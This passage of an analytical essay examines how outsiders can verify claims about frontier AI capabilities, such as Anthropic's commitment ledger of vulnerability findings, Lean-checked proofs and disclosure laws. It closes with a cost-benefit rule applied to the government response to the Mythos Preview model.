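One opened entry shows why readers should check who recorded a date. The listed commitment date for Anthropic's *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src*, about two flaws in the FreeBSD operating system, is 19 March 2026, but the file contains a creation date of 14 May. A code computed from that file cannot be from March unless someone entered a future creation date. The file also dates the discovery to the day after the company reported the flaws to FreeBSD, so the discovery date is probably when someone logged them.

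Anthropic (2026) explains on the ledger that commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the code. It also lists FreeBSD's acknowledgement on 18 March, which FreeBSD could confirm, as other evidence that it knew of the FreeBSD flaws that month. The code adds nothing to that evidence. A commitment proves a date no earlier than when someone outside the company first had a copy of the code, for example in a web archive or a newspaper.

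Developers can also fail to open a commitment on time. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found in June that ten entries had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being opened. An entry on the wolfSSL cryptography library is marked as revealed, but Anthropic is withholding the file because it mentions other flaws that are still secret, according to *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026). That is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders cannot check the code until Anthropic releases the file.

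Someone could also publish codes for ten different predictions and later open only the one that came true. The ledger guards against this by letting readers count the codes that stay unopened. Anthropic promises in *About this dashboard* (2026) never to remove a code, even when it withdraws the finding.

### What a commitment leaves unproved

A matching code does not show whether the document is true. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their codes "could be empty". Once a file is open, the best evidence that a flaw was real is often a statement from the company responsible for the software. For example, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, confirmed a flaw in Firecracker, its program for running virtual machines, and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. This confirmation is credible because AWS had no reason to invent a flaw in its own product.

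A code also doesn't show that a finding is important. The Firecracker flaw, for example, affects only an optional setting that is off by default. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined ledger entries that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Security firms working with Anthropic had agreed with Claude far more often than the maintainers did, giving the same rating in 88% of the cases they reviewed. Maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings are probably the better guide to the danger.

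Garrity also noticed that the ledger contained more withdrawn entries (245) than fixed ones (202), and questioned Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of the findings it had checked were real. The withdrawals are weaker evidence against that claim than they seem, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone else had already found the flaw or when an edit gives the file a new code. It is more troubling that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws at the time, more than twice the number marked fixed in the ledger.

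The hardest thing to prove is that the AI did the work. FreeBSD's notice of 26 March about the 17-year-old flaw credited Nicholas Carlini "using Claude", without naming the model. A critic suspected it was the older Opus 4.6. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* now includes an update in which Carlini confirms by email that it was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic staff had been able to use since 24 February. If readers accept Carlini's word about the model, the notice shows that Mythos Preview had found the flaw at least 12 days before the announcement. A sealed transcript recording the model's version would have been better evidence, especially if an outside tester had sealed it.

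### Results that anyone can check

Mathematics allows a stronger form of evidence, because a computer can check a proof. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 (roughly 325) came with proof code for this purpose, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones by fixed logical rules. Anyone can run it, so nobody has to trust OpenAI's staff, graders or choice of examples.

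People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. The proof code does not show how much people helped the model or when the model first gained the ability. But the result itself is no longer in question, which removes the largest source of doubt about most first-appearance claims.

Experts can sometimes check a dangerous result almost as decisively. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and a candidate in a US government competition for new standards. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their scheme on 29 July. They had a strong motive to find a mistake in the attack, so their confirmation is excellent evidence that it works. Anthropic's account is still the only source for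 how the researchers and the model divided the work.

For hacking claims, a tester can come close to this without publishing an exploit. The tester sets up a computer with the target software, puts a random secret on it, and asks the model to retrieve the secret. ExploitGym works in a similar way. A correct answer proves that the break-in succeeded and, if the tester also runs the model, that no human hacker stepped in. The tester may learn how the exploit works from the recorded traffic, so the developer needs to trust the tester with the method.

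No program can confirm that a chatbot would help a novice in a biology laboratory, so claims of this kind still depend on slow trials with people.

### What the law brings to light

Developers must disclose some information even if no outsider asks for it. As of December 2026, the main disclosure duties differ in who receives the information and when.

| Measure | What it reveals | To whom | When |
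|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety policy and summaries of risk assessments | The public | By a model's release |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's emergency office | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| California's SB 53 | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's emergency office | Normally every three months |
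| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | The state | Within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | A detailed report on the model | The EU's AI Office | Normally by release |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | The AI Office | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| US executive order, June 2026 | The model itself | The US government | Up to 30 days before release |
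| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls | An outside auditor | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained more efficiently could have a dangerous ability and still fall below the training threshold. The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Larkspur's skill at reading stored mail might not meet that definition, even if Aldermoor were large enough to be covered.

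New York's law sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but does not yet apply. Both laws mostly treat an incident as something that has gone wrong, so a developer that finds a new dangerous ability in a controlled test, with no harm and no loss of control, would usually have no incident to report.

The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The code also requires outside evaluation of many of the most advanced models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The AI Office sees the full report, but the public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

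The US executive order promises officials the earliest look, but its framework is voluntary and the public learns little from it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government has nevertheless created a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

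Under the Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The hiring deadline also does not set a date for publishing the auditors' findings.

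Companies' own policies add deadlines. In its policy, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months and sets a 30-day deadline for certain models that it uses only internally. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of missing one of its deadlines for Mythos Preview. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model falls under the rule, a date that outsiders cannot see. In California, SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish under it, and they can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

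None of these measures requires a developer to tell the public promptly that a model in internal use has gained a dangerous ability. Officials may learn of it from a quarterly summary or during early access, so the measures help them more than they help forecasters.

### Acting before a claim is verified

Officials often have to decide before good evidence arrives. Let F be the cost of acting on a claim that turns out to be false, and B the net loss from ignoring one that turns out to be true. If p is the probability that the claim is true, acting is worthwhile when

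p > F / (F + B)

The threshold is low for cheap steps that prevent a lot of harm and high for expensive ones. The figures below are invented and can be read as millions of dollars.

| Step | F | B | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell agencies to install software updates faster | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Have a government institute test the model | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| Ask the developer to limit access for a month | 20 | 60 | 25% |
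| Force the developer to withdraw the model | 150 | 50 | 75% |

In the earlier example, the developer's report alone (56% probability) would justify the first three steps, but forcing a withdrawal would have to wait for the independent repetition (93%).

Even above the threshold, it can be better to wait if verification is close. Acting at once wastes F if the claim is false, while waiting exposes people to harm if it is true. Waiting is better when

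(1 − p) × F > p × weekly harm × weeks until verification

Suppose a claim is 80% likely to be true and a tester will settle the matter in two weeks. Withdrawing the model would prevent 5 units of harm a week if the claim is true, but waste 150 units if it is false. The expected harm from waiting is 8, less than the expected waste of 30 from acting at once, so the government should wait. Software updates would waste only 1 unit if the claim is false, an expected waste of 0.2, so delaying them would make sense only if almost no harm were at stake.

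A step that expires unless someone renews it has a smaller F, because a mistake lasts only until the deadline. Officials can therefore act on weaker evidence if they set an end date first.

The hardest part of the rule to estimate is B, the harm from ignoring a true claim. Officials can use tests and trends to estimate the probability that a claim is true, but nobody has good data on the harm from a new kind of attack. If B is 500 instead of 50, the threshold for forcing a withdrawal falls from 75% to 23%. Two officials may therefore agree about what a model can do but disagree about withdrawing it, because one expects ten times as much harm.

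### The response to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026 put officials in this position. The company limited access to Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, and almost nobody else could check its claims.

US officials responded within weeks. Claw Times cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called senior bankers to a meeting in Washington that month and encouraged them to use the model to look for flaws in their systems. The evidence for other steps is weaker. News Anarchist (2026) reports that the National Security Agency was already using Mythos Preview, and that on 20 April the White House budget office told agencies in a memo to start using it to find flaws in government networks. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before.

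Critics had good reasons to think this hasty. Almost all of the flaws were still secret, so officials were relying largely on the company that made the model. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complains that the system card gave only seven of its 244 pages to the claim that the model was too dangerous to release. Those pages did not compare it with fuzzers, the conventional programs that feed software random input until it breaks. Anthropic did compare Mythos Preview with its own earlier model, but officials deciding whether to buy a new tool would also want a comparison with the tools they already have. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and objected that the company still withheld details and asked for trust.

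The argument that the response was prudent holds even if the announcement was exaggerated, because searching for flaws and repairing them helps either way. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the older Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. They recommended that organisations start with such models and install updates faster. A bank that followed this advice would have been safer even if Mythos Preview had been no better than Opus 4.6. In the rule's terms, F was small and might have been negative.

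In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to 12 months, so waiting two months for verification would have used up between a sixth and a third of the time available to prepare. AISI's tests and the later benchmarks then supported the claim of a large advance in building exploits more strongly than the claim about finding flaws.

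On balance, urging banks and agencies to search their systems was justified on the evidence available in April. Treating the announced number of critical flaws as fact would not have been justified, because maintainers rated many of them much lower. Widening access to the model was less clearly justified, because it also created more ways for the model to leak. Within weeks, Anthropic was investigating a report that a group on the chat service Discord had gained access to Mythos Preview through one of the company's suppliers. Anthropic said it had found no sign that its own systems were affected.

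Officials who urged everyone to look for flaws also needed to ask who would fix them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs. By 2 November, those totals had risen to 5,087 and 629. Anthropic had sent nearly two-thirds of the reports without an outside firm's review, so volunteers had to sort real flaws from false alarms. In April, governments could also have justified paying people to check and repair this software, since the older models were already finding more flaws than maintainers could fix.
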